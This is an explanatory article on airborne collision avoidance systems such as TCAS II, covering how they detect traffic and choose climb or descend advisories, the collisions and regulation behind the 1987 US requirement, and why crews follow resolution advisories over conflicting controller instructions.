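# Airborne collision avoidance systems and conflicts between automated advice and controllers' instructions

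## How aircraft are kept apart and what a collision warning tells the crew

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) is onboard equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots when one may be about to hit theirs. Airliners carry a version called TCAS II (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which also instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It works without input from the ground. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide have it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook for pilots and controllers from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

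Because TCAS II works independently of air traffic control, a crew can receive opposite instructions from the two. Suppose an airliner is cruising at flight level 360 (FL 360, or 36,000 ft on a standard pressure setting) when the controller notices another aircraft at the same level and tells the crew to descend. As they start down, a synthetic voice announces "Climb, climb". The crew has about five seconds to begin the right manoeuvre and does not know what the other crew has heard. Pilots received conflicting instructions like these over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, and 71 people died when two aircraft collided. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS. How well this works depends on what people and machines do in those few seconds.

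### The layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is planning. Airspace designers lay out routes and levels, and flow managers limit how many aircraft enter a busy area at once. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by researchers at Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) give the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd levels and westbound aircraft at even ones, so that head-on traffic does not share a level. Plans cannot allow for everything, because aircraft run late, turn to avoid storms, and have to pass through one another's levels as they climb and descend.

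Controllers resolve the conflicts that planning does not prevent. Each controller is responsible for separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, typically 1,000 ft vertically or a few miles horizontally. The controller watches radar positions and altitudes and gives instructions by radio. In some airspace, pilots are responsible for separation themselves. A controller may also transfer responsibility to a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft.

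The third layer, collision avoidance, is for when the first two have failed. Part of it is on the ground, where a computer projects the radar tracks forward, usually no more than about two minutes, and puts a short-term conflict alert (STCA) on the controller's screen if two aircraft are about to lose separation. The alert includes no advice. The controller has to notice it, work out a solution and transmit it, and the pilot has to hear it, read it back and act. The alert should come at least 30 seconds before any TCAS instruction, but EUROCONTROL warns that it can come much later, occasionally after the TCAS instruction. So a controller may be responding properly to the ground alert while TCAS is directing the crew to do something else.

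In the air, the third layer consists of TCAS and the pilots' own eyes. See-and-avoid, the principle that pilots look out for other aircraft and steer clear of them, depends on the weather and on having enough time. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close a nautical mile every four seconds. An aircraft on a steady collision course stays at almost the same spot on the windscreen, so there is little movement to catch the eye. EUROCONTROL notes that a pilot who sees the other aircraft may still fail to avoid it because the sighting comes too late, the pilot misjudges the relative motion, or the other aircraft makes an unhelpful manoeuvre. The pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

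Together, these layers have made midair collisions rare. Katz and colleagues put the present rate for jet transports at about one collision per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's 75 million hours a year. Since 1970, traffic has grown eightfold while the rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 100. Radar, ground alerts, training and procedures all improved over the same period, so we can't tell from this record how much of the decline is due to TCAS.

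### What TCAS can detect

TCAS depends on transponders, the radio devices that answer interrogations from ground radar with an aircraft's identity and altitude. A TCAS unit sends its own interrogations, about once a second to an aircraft that might pose a threat. It calculates range from the time the reply takes to arrive, reads altitude from the reply itself, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. Mode C transponders supply altitude. The newer Mode S adds a unique address for each aircraft and a data link, which two TCAS II units use to coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

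This method cannot detect an aircraft that does not reply. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warned in its 2011 introduction to TCAS II that the system gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. If the transponder replies but does not report altitude, TCAS can warn of the traffic but cannot advise a manoeuvre.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), a newer technology, transmits without being interrogated. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Washington collision of January 2025, describes the system. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft. The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but it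 did not require ADS-B In when the report came out in January 2026. Some TCAS II units use the broadcasts to make fewer interrogations, but none uses them to choose a manoeuvre.

TCAS is weakest at measuring bearing. EUROCONTROL reports that the error is usually no more than 5 degrees but can exceed 30. At a range of five miles, a 30-degree error puts an aircraft about two and a half miles from its true position. Altitude reports, by contrast, come in steps of 25 or 100 ft. An instruction to turn could therefore send an aircraft towards the threat, while an instruction to climb or descend rests on much better data. This is the main reason TCAS II gives only vertical advice. Katz and colleagues give two other reasons: airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and a climb or descent leaves the aircraft on its route.

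If two aircraft are dangerously close and neither crew has reported a TCAS instruction, EUROCONTROL advises the controller to order a turn, because a turn will not contradict any vertical instruction the crews may be following.

### What the crew sees, hears and does

The traffic advisory (TA) is the milder of the two warnings. A European Union regulation (European Union, 2011) defines it as an indication that "the proximity of another aircraft is a potential threat". The crew hears "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol on the traffic display turns into a yellow or amber circle. The height difference appears beside the symbol in hundreds of feet, with an arrow if the other aircraft is climbing or descending. A TA normally comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

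The pilots then look for the other aircraft and get ready for a possible instruction, though most TAs are not followed by one. They do not manoeuvre, because the controller's separation is often still intact when a TA sounds, and a crew that climbs or turns on its own initiative may lose it. The display is also a poor basis for manoeuvring, because it is centred on an aircraft that is itself moving, and on most versions the symbols do not show which way the traffic is heading.

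A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction that typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach. It usually follows a TA, though a sudden manoeuvre by the other aircraft can trigger an RA without one. The other aircraft's symbol becomes a red square, and a voice announces the manoeuvre: "Climb, climb", "Descend, descend" or "Level off, level off". On many aircraft, a red band on the vertical speed scale marks the rates the pilot must avoid, and a green band marks the rate to fly. Some RAs call for no change. For example, "Monitor vertical speed" means the present path is safe as long as the pilot keeps the vertical speed out of the red band.

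On most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of g. At 500 knots, the pilot has to raise the nose only about two degrees to go from level flight to a climb of 1,500 ft per minute. If TCAS then strengthens the advisory, or reverses it ("Descend, descend NOW"), the pilot has two and a half seconds to respond.

Katz and colleagues explain that when TCAS compares possible manoeuvres, it assumes the pilot will respond after exactly five seconds. At 1,500 ft per minute an aircraft climbs or descends 25 ft every second, so a crew that reacts five seconds later than assumed loses about 125 ft of vertical distance. That is more than the vertical threshold for a near midair collision (NMAC), which safety studies count when two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

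According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, American crews must not manoeuvre on a TA alone and must obey an RA immediately. Stall, wind shear and ground warnings take priority over an RA, and a pilot who cannot follow an RA must still never fly against it.

If the manoeuvre takes them away from their clearance, the pilots tell the controller "TCAS RA" once they have a moment to spare. They leave out the direction of the manoeuvre because it may change. The controller answers "Roger" and stops giving those aircraft instructions that would alter their paths. When the voice announces "Clear of conflict", the crew returns to its clearance and tells the controller.

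RAs are meant to prevent collisions, not to maintain separation, so an RA does not mean that a controller has made a mistake. EUROCONTROL finds that in more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still had their required separation when the RA began.

### TCAS I, TCAS II and ACAS X

TCAS I gives only TAs and leaves any manoeuvre to the pilot. In the United States it is the minimum for turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. TCAS II gives both kinds of advisory, and larger airliners must carry it or an approved equivalent.

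ACAS X is the successor to TCAS II. It looks up its advice in tables computed in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move, and it can use ADS-B positions as well as transponder replies. The Xa version is for airliners, Xr for helicopters and Xu for unmanned aircraft. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable since November 2022, also covers Xo, an addition to Xa that suppresses unwanted alerts on approaches to parallel runways. A European Union regulation (2025) accepts Xa as an alternative to version 7.1, the latest TCAS II software. However, the NTSB found no Xa system in operation by January 2026, more than seven years after the standards were complete.

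### What the controller knows and what the system measures

The controller knows which level each crew is heading for and what other traffic is nearby. TCAS has no data on clearances or on the altitude the pilot has set in the autopilot. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards FL 350 while another cruises at FL 360, the controller knows that the first will level off 1,000 ft below the second. TCAS has only the rate of climb to work from, so it may issue an unnecessary RA.

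In the final half-minute, the advantage shifts from the controller to TCAS. Ground radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds, while TCAS updates every second. An aircraft descending at 1,500 ft per minute loses 250 ft in ten seconds, so one that appears level on the controller's screen may already be descending. TCAS also measures its own aircraft's altitude to the nearest foot and receives, through the data link, the direction that the other aircraft's TCAS has selected. The controller normally does not know about an RA until a pilot reports it, and pilots are busiest at that moment. Some countries send RAs to controllers' screens automatically, with a delay of up to several seconds.

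This division of knowledge is a good argument for letting TCAS decide in the last moments of an encounter, provided the other aircraft does not undo the manoeuvre, which is not guaranteed. According to EUROCONTROL, only one of the two aircraft receives an RA in about 80 per cent of RA encounters. The other crew is flying as before and may well be following the controller's instructions.

### Where the evidence comes from

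Accident investigations give the most detailed account of single events. Investigators can often use cockpit recordings, radar data and interviews to reconstruct what each person knew at each second. But because investigations start from failures, they cannot establish how often crews handle the same situation well. Flight records can at least partly establish this. Analysts use radar and onboard data from many encounters to measure how soon, and in which direction, aircraft moved after a resolution advisory (RA), though altitude data over time do not explain why a pilot hesitated.

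Researchers put controllers and pilots in a simulator and change one thing, such as whether the RA appears on the controller's screen. This isolates the effect of the change better than any comparison in real traffic, but the groups are small and the participants know that something is going to happen. In-service experience, for example with autopilots that fly the RA automatically, comes from real conditions, but there is seldom a matched group of aircraft without the equipment for comparison.

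Collisions are too rare to measure the risk directly, so researchers rely on computer simulation. They generate large numbers of artificial encounters, run them with and without the collision avoidance system, and count the near midair collisions in each set. The result depends heavily on how they assume pilots will respond. If the simulated crews all react correctly in five seconds and real ones do not, the estimated benefit will be too large.

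## The collisions and research that led to the 1987 requirement for TCAS

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at 21,000 ft over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, so they were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Controllers could offer little help. In 1955 only two of the country's 20 en-route control centres had radar, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the magazine Aerospace America, the wreckage suggested that the DC-7 had banked right and lowered its nose relative to the Constellation, so its pilots may have tried to avoid the collision at the last second.

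The public outcry led Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1958. The airlines had been looking for an onboard warning system since 1955, as a backup to controllers and for airspace that controllers did not cover, and the outcry made that search more urgent.

### Measuring danger in seconds

A fixed distance is a poor trigger for a collision alarm because the warning time it gives depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. Two airliners flying head-on at 300 knots each cover the last three nautical miles between them in 18 seconds. If one is overtaking the other by 30 knots, the same distance takes six minutes. Histories of the field credit J. S. Morrel (often spelled Morrell), an engineer at Bendix Radio, with the idea of measuring danger by the time left before a collision. The usual estimate of that time, range divided by closing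 speed, is called tau, and TCAS still uses it.

Morrel (1957), in *Physical Aspects of Collision Avoidance*, argued that starting early nearly always helps more than manoeuvring harder. An aircraft that accelerates upwards at a quarter of g moves about 100 ft in five seconds and 400 ft in ten, while doubling the acceleration for five seconds gives only 200 ft. A manoeuvre can never increase the miss distance by more than it moves the aircraft, and Morrel warned that the increase may be much smaller unless the pilot has about 30 seconds or more.

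He also concluded that, for basic physical reasons, it was probably impossible to build a system that needed no help from the other aircraft, so the other aircraft would have to carry equipment too. Engineers and aircraft owners disagreed for the next two decades about what that equipment should be.

### Why the first systems failed

By 1971 several manufacturers had built cooperative systems, and at congressional hearings that year the industry asked for a rule requiring aircraft to carry one. The FAA replied that the equipment needed more testing, and it tested three designs between 1972 and 1976.

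McDonnell Douglas's EROS relied on synchronised clocks. Each aircraft transmitted in its own time slot, and a receiver calculated the range from how late the signal arrived. A clock error of a millionth of a second shifted the range by about 1,000 ft, so EROS also needed equipment on the ground. In RCA's SECANT and Honeywell's AVOIDS, one aircraft sent a signal and timed the other's reply, so neither system needed a shared clock.

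According to *Air Safety* (1986), a fact sheet from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the FAA considered AVOIDS the best of the three. But all three interfered with radar altimeters and had a false alarm problem in dense traffic. The FAA's *Aircraft Separation Assurance Technical Developments* (1979), a paper for a House subcommittee, explains that false alarms are hard to avoid near an airport because aircraft there are constantly turning, and two may point at each other for a few seconds without any danger. A pilot who obeys a false alarm may fly into the path of a third aircraft.

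The worst problem was that each system detected only aircraft carrying the same equipment. Some 2,200 of the roughly 240,000 aircraft in the United States were airliners, so if airlines had been the only buyers of AVOIDS, it would have warned them about less than 1 per cent of the fleet. Nearly every owner would have had to buy the equipment before anyone got much protection. Estimates from 1975 put the cost at about $11,000 for an airliner and $1,200 for the simplest light-aircraft version.

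### Using the transponders already on board

The FAA began work in 1974 on the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), which avoided this problem by using the transponders that aircraft already carried for ground radar. The first airline to install BCAS could immediately detect the more than 100,000 aircraft that had transponders, whatever equipment other owners decided to buy. In 1976 the airlines and the main associations of pilots and aircraft owners supported the change.

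One study from that year seems to favour the older designs, but it assumed that far more aircraft would carry them. The MITRE Corporation, an FAA contractor, examined 228 midair collisions from 1964 to 1972 and concluded that dedicated equipment, together with air traffic control, could have prevented all of them, while BCAS and air traffic control could have prevented 120. GAO explains that MITRE assumed all 240,000 aircraft would carry the dedicated equipment but only the airliners would carry BCAS. The FAA called the comparison incorrect, and these assumptions support its objection.

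When BCAS sent out an interrogation, all the transponders in range answered, and replies from aircraft at similar distances overlapped. In dense traffic the replies became unreadable, a problem called synchronous garble. OTA reports that solving it required expensive equipment on the ground.

### San Diego and the choice of TCAS

On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 struck a Cessna 172 over San Diego, and 144 people died. The airliner's crew had told the controller they could see the traffic ahead, but then lost sight of it. A conflict alert sounded at the radar facility 19 seconds before the collision, but the controllers did not act on it because they believed the crew still had the Cessna in view. See-and-avoid and the ground alert had both failed, and the 727 had no equipment to warn its pilots independently.

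Three months later the FAA announced a new safety plan. In a 1979 paper, it acknowledged that conflict alerts gave no effective backup if a controller or pilot then made a mistake. The FAA proposed to require BCAS on airliners by January 1985, but it did not expect an airborne system to be adequate everywhere. Around busy airports, ground computers would send advice to the cockpit over a data link. Engineers could tailor those computers to each airport's runways and procedures.

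In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, chose an improved version of BCAS and renamed it TCAS. It adjusted its transmission power, used directional antennas and could address a Mode S transponder individually, so that the others did not reply. The FAA expected it to handle traffic ten times as dense as BCAS could. Because TCAS needed no ground equipment, it could work outside radar coverage, and neither the controller nor the controller's computer had any part in choosing the manoeuvre.

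Helms wanted TCAS in operation by mid-1985. By 1986 the programme manager expected the first commercial units around 1990, and the FAA still planned to let the airlines decide whether to buy it. Officials thought that once one airline had TCAS, the others would follow for fear of being sued after a collision. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed, telling a Senate subcommittee in October 1985 that widespread use would probably come only through regulation. Between 1967 and 1987, the NTSB made 116 recommendations to the FAA on reducing the risk of midair collisions, and eleven of them called for an onboard system.

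### Cerritos and the 1987 law

On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 descending towards Los Angeles collided with a single-engine Piper over the suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people, some of them on the ground. The Piper's pilot had entered the controlled airspace around Los Angeles without a clearance, and the controller did not know the plane was there.

The Piper's transponder did not report altitude, so even TCAS II on the DC-9 could have given only a traffic advisory. For a resolution advisory to prevent another collision like the one at Cerritos, airliners would need TCAS II and light aircraft would need transponders that reported altitude.

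The *Congressional Record* lists House remarks on an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Act in March and November 1987. The FAA proposed its own TCAS rule in August. On 30 December the president signed the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act, which left the FAA no choice about whether to require TCAS. It gave the agency 18 months to finish certifying TCAS II, then allowed 30 months to install it on every passenger airliner with more than 30 seats. The Act also ordered a rule on altitude-reporting transponders. In June 1988 the FAA adopted a rule that would require them within 30 miles of the busiest airports and above 10,000 ft, among other places.

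The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the final rule published that January, gave larger airliners until 30 December 1991 to install TCAS. Turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats had until February 1995 to install the simpler TCAS I. The rule also applied to foreign airlines flying in the United States, but not to aircraft that carried only cargo.

### What the airline trials could show

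TCAS had by then flown on only a few airliners. Piedmont Airlines carried early equipment on two Boeing 727s from November 1981, but the pilots could not see its displays. In a second trial, from March 1987 to January 1988, one Piedmont crew at a time could use the advice, though only in visual conditions. That unit had no Mode S and could not coordinate with another TCAS. The pilots liked the help in spotting traffic, but the equipment gave more alerts than expected.

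United Airlines flew more complete equipment on two aircraft in 1988. In 2,066 hours it produced 933 traffic advisories, about one every two hours, and 68 resolution advisories, about one every 30 hours. United judged TCAS highly desirable, provided that engineers removed disruptive and unnecessary advisories. Northwest Airlines began a similar trial with two aircraft that October.

Work done alongside the trials addressed a more dangerous fault. If the other aircraft changed its path after a resolution advisory, the software could mark its advice invalid and leave the crew with no guidance. A revision called Change 6 let TCAS calculate another manoeuvre, but neither United nor Northwest had flown with it when the FAA issued its rule.

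These trials gave good evidence that TCAS worked in airline service and that pilots found it useful. They gave much less evidence about what would happen when thousands of aircraft had it, because two equipped aircraft at one airline would seldom meet in a conflict and few controllers would ever handle an RA. OTA found no fundamental flaw, but it wrote of the interaction between pilots, controllers and TCAS that "the human dimension escapes prediction". It proposed equipping 15 to 30 per cent of the fleet during 1990 and studying the results before equipping the rest.

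Congress later relaxed the timetable. The amended rule, which the website Pilotfriend reproduces, required TCAS II on half of the covered airliners by 30 December 1991 and on all of them by 30 December 1993. The deadline for the smaller aircraft moved to the end of 1995.

### Objections to the requirement

The FAA received 70 comments on its proposal, and 32 of them mentioned the cost. A 1983 agency study had estimated the price of a TCAS II unit at about $67,000 before installation. In the final rule, the FAA estimated the total cost to the large airlines at $563 million over 15 years, in 1987 dollars and discounted to present value.

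The benefit was much harder to estimate because collisions involving large airliners were so rare that the FAA had only two recent ones to work from. It first used a model in which risk grows with the square of traffic, since twice as many aircraft can form about four times as many pairs. It then dropped the model as too simple for a system with air traffic control. It finally estimated that two to seven such collisions might happen over 15 years without new measures.

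| Collisions prevented | Estimated benefit | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $207 million | $3.28 million |
| 5 | $517 million | $1.12 million |
| 6 | $621 million | $880,000 |
| 7 | $724 million | $710,000 |

By these figures, TCAS II would have to prevent six collisions to cover its cost, which is near the top of the range. Some of the benefit also came from the new transponder rule, and the FAA could not separate the two. The FAA argued that preventing a disaster would also protect public confidence in flying, a benefit it had not priced, and noted that Congress had already decided the question. The economic case for the large airlines was therefore uncertain on the FAA's numbers. The case for TCAS I was stronger because its estimated benefits exceeded its cost throughout the range.

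The Air Line Pilots Association preferred to wait for TCAS III, which would also advise turns, but the FAA said usable units were many years away. One commenter, James Pope, claimed that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS and ignored equipment that was ready. The FAA answered that the General Accounting Office had investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them. Foreign airlines objected that the United States was acting before ICAO had agreed on international standards, which ICAO expected to apply from late 1990, but the FAA said the law allowed it no exception.

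One manufacturer asked the FAA to make the pilot's response to an advisory standard and mandatory, arguing that TCAS could not be effective otherwise. The agency replied that a mandatory response was neither necessary nor appropriate. It also refused requests to give pilots immunity for following or ignoring an RA, because the captain remained responsible for the aircraft. American crews must now obey an RA immediately, as the manufacturer had asked.

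Controllers objected more loudly once TCAS was in wide use. In a survey from the FAA's programme for monitoring the introduction of TCAS, controllers expressed "strong negative feelings" about the system's effectiveness and usefulness (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). They were particularly upset when pilots manoeuvred without telling them first. Some wanted TCAS switched off, or limited to traffic advisories, until engineers had fixed its problems. Pilots generally accepted the system but also had complaints.

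Mellone and Frank (1993), who analysed incident reports for NASA, also found growing resistance among controllers. Because the reports were voluntary, they cannot be used to estimate how often pilots surprised controllers in this way, but the worry did come from real encounters. Before the requirement, studies of radar data had suggested that nine in ten RAs would call for an altitude change of less than 300 ft, too little to disturb other traffic, but in service the changes were often much larger. New software in May 1993 was meant to reduce needless advisories at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off. Pilots still did not have to ask permission before following an RA, because asking would have used up time that TCAS was meant to save.

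### The requirement spreads beyond the United States

European countries required TCAS II or its equivalent from January 2000, with a transition period that ended on 31 March 2001. Their rule covered commercial aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kg, so it included large freighters. ICAO adopted a worldwide requirement with similar limits after a 1996 collision near Charkhi Dadri, India, but it did not apply until January 2003.

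In mid-2002, a large airliner could still legally fly without TCAS in countries that had no rule requiring it. The US requirement was based on the number of passenger seats, so it did not cover cargo aircraft. Congress had told the FAA in April 2000 to extend it to large cargo aircraft, but Aviation Today (2002) reported that the new rule was still a proposal and that cargo airlines thought ADS-B would prevent collisions better. The FAA issued the final rule in 2003, explaining that cargo traffic had grown considerably since the early days of TCAS and that the risk of a collision had grown with it.

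These gaps did not cause the collision over Überlingen on 1 July 2002. One of the two aircraft was a cargo Boeing 757, but both had TCAS II and both crews received resolution advisories, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

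## How the system decides when and which way to manoeuvre

TCAS II repeats the same cycle about once a second. It interrogates nearby aircraft, tracks them and tests whether any is a threat. If one is, TCAS II chooses a direction for the manoeuvre (the sense) and then a strength, which is the vertical speed to fly or to avoid. It coordinates with the other aircraft if that aircraft also has TCAS II, and it keeps checking the result until the two aircraft are moving apart. The FAA's introduction to version 7.1 describes these steps but leaves out many special cases.

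### Finding and tracking other aircraft

A Mode S transponder transmits its address once a second without being interrogated. TCAS receives these transmissions and then interrogates that address, every five seconds while the other aircraft is far away and every second once it comes near enough for a TA.

TCAS cannot address Mode C transponders individually, so it has to handle the overlapping replies that BCAS could not handle in dense traffic. Replies from two aircraft overlap if their distances from the TCAS aircraft differ by less than about 1.7 nautical miles. TCAS separates the replies with a technique called whisper-shout. It starts with a weak interrogation, which only some transponders pick up. It then sends a pulse that silences most of those, followed by a slightly stronger interrogation that draws replies from a new group. TCAS transmits 24 of these steps ahead of the aircraft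 every second.

TCAS signals use the same two frequencies as ground radar. Each TCAS unit therefore counts the other units within about 30 nautical miles and reduces its own transmissions as the number grows. This is meant to keep TCAS activity from blocking any transponder for more than 2 per cent of the time.

TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how fast the range is shrinking and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. Vertical speed is harder to calculate. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft per minute takes four seconds to cover 100 ft, so if its transponder reports altitude in steps of 100 ft, several seconds may pass before the reported altitude changes. When the altitude track is poor, TCAS may delay an RA or not give one.

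### When TCAS gives an advisory

TCAS applies a range test and an altitude test, and both must be met. The range test uses tau, which is the range in nautical miles divided by the closing speed in knots, multiplied by 3,600 to give seconds. Two jets closing at 960 knots have a tau of 35 seconds when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart. The altitude test similarly divides the height difference by the rate at which it is shrinking.

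The thresholds depend on the aircraft's own altitude. The FAA lists these values for RAs, which TCAS withholds altogether close to the ground:

| Own altitude | TA at | RA at | Minimum range setting for RA (DMOD) | Vertical distance sought (ALIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 350 ft |
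| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 ft |

Longer thresholds give the crew more time but also trigger advisories for more aircraft that would have passed safely. At low altitude, near airports, the designers accepted shorter warnings to reduce needless advisories.

The figures for high altitude match what happened over Überlingen. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the Boeing 757's crew received a TA 50 seconds before the collision and an RA 36 seconds before it.

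Plain tau fails when two aircraft close slowly. If one jet is overtaking another by 30 knots, tau does not drop to 35 seconds until they are 0.3 nautical miles apart, and a slight turn by either aircraft could then use up the remaining distance at once. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, which includes the distance DMOD from the table. If r is the range:

modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) ÷ (r × closing speed)

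Modified tau reaches zero at DMOD rather than at zero range, so an aircraft that comes within DMOD always meets the range test, however slowly it is closing. In the overtaking example, the RA threshold moves out from 0.3 to about 1.25 nautical miles. At a closing speed of 960 knots, it moves out by only about 0.1 nautical miles.

The altitude test has a similar safeguard. Two aircraft flying level have no vertical closing speed, so TCAS also checks whether they are within a fixed height of each other. Between 20,000 and 42,000 ft, that height is 850 ft for a TA and 700 ft for an RA. Jets cruising 1,000 ft apart therefore pass without an advisory. But a jet still climbing to its level at 2,000 ft per minute meets the 35-second vertical test when it is 1,167 ft below the other, shortly before it levels off.

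Tau also does not include the horizontal distance between two aircraft when they pass. Since version 7.0, TCAS has estimated this distance from range and bearing, and it withholds the RA when the estimate is large enough.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once another aircraft has met both tests for an RA, TCAS extends that aircraft's track in a straight line to the closest point of approach. It then calculates where its own aircraft would be at that moment if it climbed and if it descended. Both calculations assume the standard response, which is a five-second delay followed by acceleration at a quarter of g to a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute.

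TCAS generally picks the direction that leaves the greater vertical distance, but it avoids sending the aircraft through the other's altitude if it can. Suppose a jet at high altitude has a threat 300 ft below it, and the threat is climbing slowly and will be 100 ft above the jet's present altitude in 35 seconds. A descent would leave about 810 ft between them but would take the jet through the other's altitude. A climb would leave about 610 ft without crossing. TCAS chooses the climb because 610 ft is more than the 600 ft it aims for at that altitude.

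Some aircraft cannot climb fast enough near their ceiling, or with flaps and landing gear extended. Their TCAS can be set to rule out climb advisories in those conditions, which leaves fewer ways to resolve the conflict.

After choosing a direction, TCAS selects the mildest advisory that still gives the required vertical distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft should pass at least 400 ft below a threat. Limiting the climb to 500 ft per minute or stopping it altogether would not achieve this, but descending at 1,500 ft per minute would, so TCAS does not instruct the pilot to descend at 2,500.

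The designers made an exception for two equipped aircraft that are climbing and descending toward each other but are still well apart in altitude. An early version might have told the descending aircraft to climb. Pilots did not follow most of these advisories, according to the FAA, and controllers found them disruptive when pilots did. Since version 7.0, TCAS has first advised the crew to reduce vertical speed, which they probably intend to do anyway. It strengthens the advice if they do not respond.

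### Coordinating with the other aircraft

Two TCAS II units coordinate by exchanging messages over the Mode S data link once a second throughout the RA. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other. If it selects a climb, it sends a message that restricts the other unit to downward advisories. The second unit then selects the strength of its downward advisory.

Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address, an identification number, then switches to the other direction, which settles the tie without negotiation.

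These messages contain the direction that TCAS has selected, but not the controller's instruction or any confirmation that the pilot is following the RA. If a crew descends despite a climb RA, the other aircraft's TCAS can detect this only from the altitude reports, after the descent has begun.

If the other aircraft has no TCAS II, TCAS chooses from the geometry alone.

### Changing and ending an advisory

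TCAS recalculates the outcome every second after the RA begins. If the expected vertical distance is too small, it can strengthen the advisory, for example from "Descend" to "Increase descent", which calls for 2,500 ft per minute. For these later advisories it assumes a response within two and a half seconds and a vertical acceleration of 0.35 g.

TCAS can also reverse an advisory from a climb to a descent, or vice versa. When both aircraft have TCAS II, only the unit on the aircraft with the lower Mode S address can start a reversal, and its message makes the other unit reverse too. TCAS allows only one such reversal per encounter, because repeated changes of direction would leave both crews trying to keep up with the latest advisory.

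If the aircraft gain the required vertical distance early, TCAS weakens the advisory to "Level off, level off" so that they don't stray further than necessary from their assigned altitudes. TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" once the range between the aircraft starts to increase, or sooner if it can establish that they will pass far enough apart horizontally.

An encounter with several threats is harder because the best way to avoid one aircraft may lead towards another. TCAS looks for a single advisory that works against all of them, and may tell the crew not to climb or descend. The FAA acknowledges that this advisory may not give the full vertical distance from every threat.

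### The arithmetic of a contrary manoeuvre

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying head-on at FL 360, closing at 960 knots. Thirty-five seconds before they would meet, TCAS tells A to climb and B to descend.

A's crew begins to climb after five seconds. Accelerating at a quarter of g, the aircraft takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 ft per minute and gains about 39 ft in that time. It then climbs at 25 ft per second for the remaining 26.9 seconds, which adds 672 ft, for a total of about 710 ft. If B descends in the same way, the vertical separation gained doubles.

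| A's crew | B's crew | Vertical distance when they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as advised | Descends, as advised | 1,420 ft |
| Climbs, as advised | Stays level | 710 ft |
| Climbs, as advised | Climbs, against the advisory | 0 ft |
| Descends, against the advisory | Climbs, against the advisory | 1,420 ft |

B's crew loses half of the available distance by staying level and all of it by climbing, because the climb cancels out the distance A's crew has gained. This is the central argument against manoeuvring contrary to an RA. If one crew ignores its advisory, the other can still solve the problem, but may be unable to if the first crew does the opposite of what the advisory instructs.

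The last row of the table shows that the two aircraft also pass safely if both crews do the reverse of what TCAS advised. In this example, it doesn't matter which aircraft climbs, as long as the crews go in different directions. A controller could arrange that by instructing each crew, provided both complied. The danger comes when one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS. Both need to use the same source, and TCAS is the one that can settle the directions within a second and without a radio call. The magazine Flight International quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the design of TCAS II allows only one procedure after an RA, which is to follow it.

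The zero vertical separation in the table depends on A's crew obeying and on both crews acting at the same time and rate. If B starts to climb five seconds after A, they pass about 125 ft apart vertically, which is still uncomfortably close.

Real crews also respond differently from the model. The BFU found that the Boeing's crew over Überlingen switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the RA, but the vertical acceleration changed by only about a tenth of g. The aircraft reached 1,500 ft per minute 14 seconds after the RA, compared with about eight seconds in the model. If its vertical speed built up evenly, it had descended about 150 ft by then, compared with 185 ft in the model, so the early start made up for most of the effect of the gentle acceleration.

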